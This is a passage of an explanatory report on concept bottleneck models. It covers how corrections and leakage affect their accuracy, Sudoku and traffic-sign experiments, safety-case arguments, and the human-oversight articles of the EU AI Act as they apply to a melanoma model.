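With the right list and a perfect reviewer, the CBM beat the black box by about four points, and one correction per robot produced nearly all of that advantage. With a reviewer who was right about 80% of the concepts, the CBM roughly matched the black box after one correction and fell behind after more corrections. A clinic should therefore calculate Gain from its own clinicians' answers rather than stored annotations.

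The lower half of the table shows how an incomplete concept list lowers accuracy. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, but feet come in ten shapes, and the training pictures contained only six. Annotators working from those pictures would list the six shapes as separate concepts. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of the other four shapes, so every foot concept was false for them and no correction could indicate that their feet were pointy. After all corrections, the CBM was right about 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. Three other designs, including the CEM, can pass extra information from the image to the label, but none of them beat the black box with this list either.

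Two reviewers with the same average accuracy may not be equally useful. Like the simulated expert, a language model got about 80% of the concepts right, but it could only guess about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. With the right list, its corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to just under 84%. When the researchers swapped the two reviewers' answers about knees, their results swapped too.

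Expert knowledge can also remove most of the benefit of corrections. Developers sometimes fix the sign of a weight to agree with expert opinion. When the researchers did this for knees with a plausible but wrong sign, the weight became zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the detector could only guess about knees, so the change would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. But correcting every concept added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint.

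When one class is rare, a model may have respectable accuracy and still be useless. In a version of the task where 87.5% of the robots were Glorps, a probabilistic CBM classified every robot as a Glorp. Perfect corrections of up to three concepts left its accuracy at about 87%. A melanoma model that behaved like this would miss every melanoma, and its reviewer could do little to fix that by correcting concepts.

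The researchers also tested corrections on Derm7pt, for which clinicians annotated seven concepts. Correcting up to five concepts raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on those annotations from 69.0% to 83.8%, but lowered the accuracy of a CBM trained on CLIP's labels from 69.7% to 60.2%. On the robots, the researchers traced a similar loss to leakage with a simple check that any developer could copy. The program "corrected" each concept to the value the model had already predicted, and accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no concept value had changed. The Derm7pt comparison shows that corrections can help to diagnose melanoma, but it does not include a black box, so it cannot be used to calculate Gain.

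### Automation with Sudoku boards

In the automation test, a model sees a picture of a completed Sudoku board and decides whether the board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts is true if one particular row, column or block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The researchers drew the boards at two resolutions and required 99% accuracy on the boards that the model labels.

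| | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| CBM's concept accuracy | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with at least one wrong concept | 25.4% | 58.7% |
| WorkSaved by the CBM, no checks | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| WorkSaved by the CBM, up to three checks per deferred board | 81.9% | 66.6% |
| WorkSaved by the CBM, all concepts checked if needed | 74.5% | 66.6% |
| WorkSaved by the black box | 2.6% | 4.3% |

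The CBM did far better than the black box. The paper suggests this is because the CBM splits the problem into detecting the 27 conditions and combining them, while the black box has to learn the whole rule at once. The CBM also had an advantage in its design, because its network groups the digits by row, column and block before it predicts anything, whereas the black box had to learn these groups from 600 training boards. Giving the black box the same grouping would make the comparison fairer.

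A drop of five points in concept accuracy cost the CBM 21 points of WorkSaved, because a single wrong concept can make a valid board look invalid. If each concept is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

which is about 50% for ε = 2.5%. The measured figure was only half as high, probably because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once, so errors tend to fall on the same boards. A clinic that reads "97.5% concept accuracy" in a brochure still has to ask how many patients have at least one wrong score.

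On sharp images, checking every concept where needed seems to have taken more time than it saved, although the results varied too much between runs to be sure. The label head was part of the problem because it had learned its rule from examples and gave uncertain predictions for boards that broke only a few conditions. As a result, about 42% of the deferred boards stayed deferred even with every concept correct. When people already know the rule, developers can write it into the head instead. In a separate test with 30% of the training labels wrong, a CBM with the written rule lost no accuracy, a CBM with a learned head lost about five points and the black box lost about twenty.

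*Measuring What Matters* says the automation results should carry over to document checks, where a valid decision also requires many conditions to hold at once. No such rule is known for melanoma. The paper also warns that models may do worse on real data than on its simplified tasks, and that readers might mistake a good benchmark result for evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

### A safety argument for a traffic-sign model

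Gain and WorkSaved measure performance, but a decision to deploy must also consider grounding, leakage and failures under new conditions. Engineers often combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They can draw this argument as a tree using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim at the top branches into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. Other boxes in the diagram record the reasoning behind each branch and the assumptions it depends on.

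*Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) uses a CBM in a safety case for driver assistance. When the car recognises a roadwork sign, it asks the driver to take over, so the most dangerous error is to miss such a sign. The researchers want to narrow what they call the semantic gap, the difference between what developers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. With an ordinary network, developers can require a minimum recall (the share of roadwork signs that the model finds) and a minimum precision, but they cannot state what a roadwork sign is. With a CBM, the researchers add four requirements: a minimum recall on roadwork signs for each of the concepts "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site symbol".

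The model was trained on German traffic signs of 43 types, described by 43 concepts. While the car is driving, the concept scores must also satisfy a set of rules. For example, every sign must have exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour. A prediction that breaks a rule raises a flag. In one case, the model misclassified a priority-road sign as a no-entry sign after detecting no colour or shape, and the rules would have flagged the error.

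The rules would not have caught the most important error. The best CBM misclassified a single roadwork sign as a yield sign because it did not detect the construction symbol. This broke no rule, since white, triangular and red-bordered is a complete and permissible description of a yield sign. The researchers' measure of severity has the same weakness, because it treats a failure as worse when more concept values are wrong. The roadwork sign had one wrong value, the lowest possible count for a wrong concept list, while a degraded picture of an ice warning had seven.

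To support the claim that the model bases its labels on its concepts, Costa de Araujo and colleagues compare its concept and label errors on 12,630 test images. The label was right whenever all the concepts were. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each type of sign has its own concept list, so a correct list already identifies the sign. In 57 images, the label was right although at least one concept was wrong. The researchers call these cases particularly critical because they suggest that the explanation may not be entirely trustworthy.

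The concept requirements assume that the network detects each concept separately, which the safety case does not establish. The researchers assigned concepts to types of sign, not to individual photographs, so a network could take the same shortcut as on CUB. It could recognise a roadwork sign by its symbol alone and still pass all four requirements. Costa de Araujo and colleagues name correlated concepts as a threat to their argument and concede that the concept detector is still a black box. They do not say what recall is required. They expect concepts to be much harder to define for pedestrians than for signs.

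### Which tests could support which claim

The traffic-sign paper builds on a general argument by Burton and Herd, which divides the safety of a machine-learning system into five sub-claims. The table applies these sub-claims to the melanoma model and matches them with the tests in the earlier sections.

| Sub-claim | For the melanoma model | Tests that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification has no serious gaps | The concept list covers what the diagnosis requires | Accuracy of a classifier that receives only the true concepts; agreement between dermatologists on each concept |
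| The data are sufficient | The images and annotations resemble the clinic's own cases | Annotation of individual images by people who do not know the diagnosis; a comparison of training images with the clinic's images |
| The design can meet the requirements | The diagnosis depends on the displayed scores, and each score on its concept | Leakage measures; occlusion tests; the same lesion with and without a ruler |
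| The performance meets the requirements | The model finds enough melanomas, and a few corrections help | Missed melanomas on new patients; corrections by clinicians who see only the image |
| People detect and limit failures in use | Staff notice false scores and unfamiliar images | Stress tests; experiments in which reviewers look for planted errors |

A strong result on one test in the table cannot make up for a missing result on another. Suppose the model finds 95% of melanomas in the test set and corrections help, but covering the streaks does not change the streaks score. The clinic then knows the model works on images like those in the test, but has no reason to expect the streaks score to be right with a new camera. The clinic must also reconsider the case for deployment after any edit to the model, because earlier results may no longer hold.

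The five sub-claims concern the machine-learning system. When a dermatologist uses the tool, the argument also needs the claim that she makes better decisions with the concept display than with the diagnosis alone. Only a trial with clinicians can support that claim, and trials so far have not consistently shown such a benefit. The equivalent claim for the car is that the driver takes over safely when asked, but this is outside the argument for the sign classifier.

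### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices. The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires a provider, such as the company that sells a melanoma model, to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for a deployer, such as a clinic, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy and robustness the deployer can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

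Human oversight is the subject of the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
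- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

Neither article requires interpretability by design. A provider could try to comply with a black box, clear instructions and an override button. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explanation techniques as one practice that helps with Article 13. The articles also don't explicitly require a trial with users, although it is hard to see how a provider could show that oversight is effective without observing people doing it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses that problem. It also notes that oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and data. A provider therefore cannot use a readable display to make up for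 poor performance.

A concept display could satisfy the wording of Article 14 and still defeat its purpose. If the streaks score responds to a printed mark, the display is an interpretation tool that leads the dermatologist to misinterpret the output. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since participants in the sparrow trial accepted many wrong labels even though they had been warned against blind trust.

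The duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that legislators considered moving medical devices out of this part of the Act but decided against it. A melanoma model will therefore have to meet both the high-risk requirements and the EU's existing rules for medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates such devices under separate law, so complying with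 the two articles does not determine what a developer must show there.

### The case for a well-tested black box

If the law permits a black box, a clinic may reasonably ask whether a more accurate one would be safer than a CBM, since a readable explanation of an error does little for the person it harms. In the traffic-sign experiment, the CBM averaged 97.34% accuracy over 50 training runs and an ordinary network 99.06%, so the CBM made nearly three times as many errors. On roadwork signs, where errors matter most, it was about two points worse on average. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the gap partly to rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1, which they did to prevent leakage, and they think further tuning could narrow it.

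Well-validated systems such as aircraft collision avoidance already run without explanations. Rudin's proposed mandate would still allow a black box for the traffic signs, because the CBM is less accurate there.

If a model misses none of 300 melanomas in a test, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, but only for patients and images like those in the test. Monitoring is supposed to catch changes after deployment, but in dermatology it reveals unnecessary referrals sooner than missed melanomas. Referred patients usually get a biopsy, which soon shows whether the referral was necessary, but a melanoma missed in a patient sent home without one may come to light only months later, perhaps at another hospital. To measure misses promptly, the clinic would have to arrange independent examinations for a random sample of the cases the model classified as benign.

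A human reviewer may not close that gap. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise, because accuracy creates trust and people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. This counts against relying on a dermatologist to catch the rare errors of a highly accurate black box or CBM, unless the CBM's concept scores make its errors easier to notice.

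The comparison therefore depends on how many errors people actually correct. Suppose a black box misses 50 of 1,000 melanomas and a CBM misses 80. If dermatologists' corrections fix 40% of the CBM's misses, 48 remain, and the CBM is slightly safer. But if the corrections also turn 1% of the 920 melanomas it had found into misses, the total rises to about 57 and the black box is safer. Dermatologists can overrule the black box too, which would lower its 50 misses. A fair trial would give dermatologists using each model the same images and the same amount of time, and count the melanomas each group misses.

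Readability can still justify a small loss of accuracy if it helps staff find faults they would otherwise discover too late. A stress test can check this by introducing a new camera or a printed mark and counting how many cases staff handle with each model before they notice the problem. A black box with a good detector for unfamiliar images might do just as well. If the CBM misses more melanomas and doesn't help staff find faults sooner, the clinic has no safety reason to prefer it.
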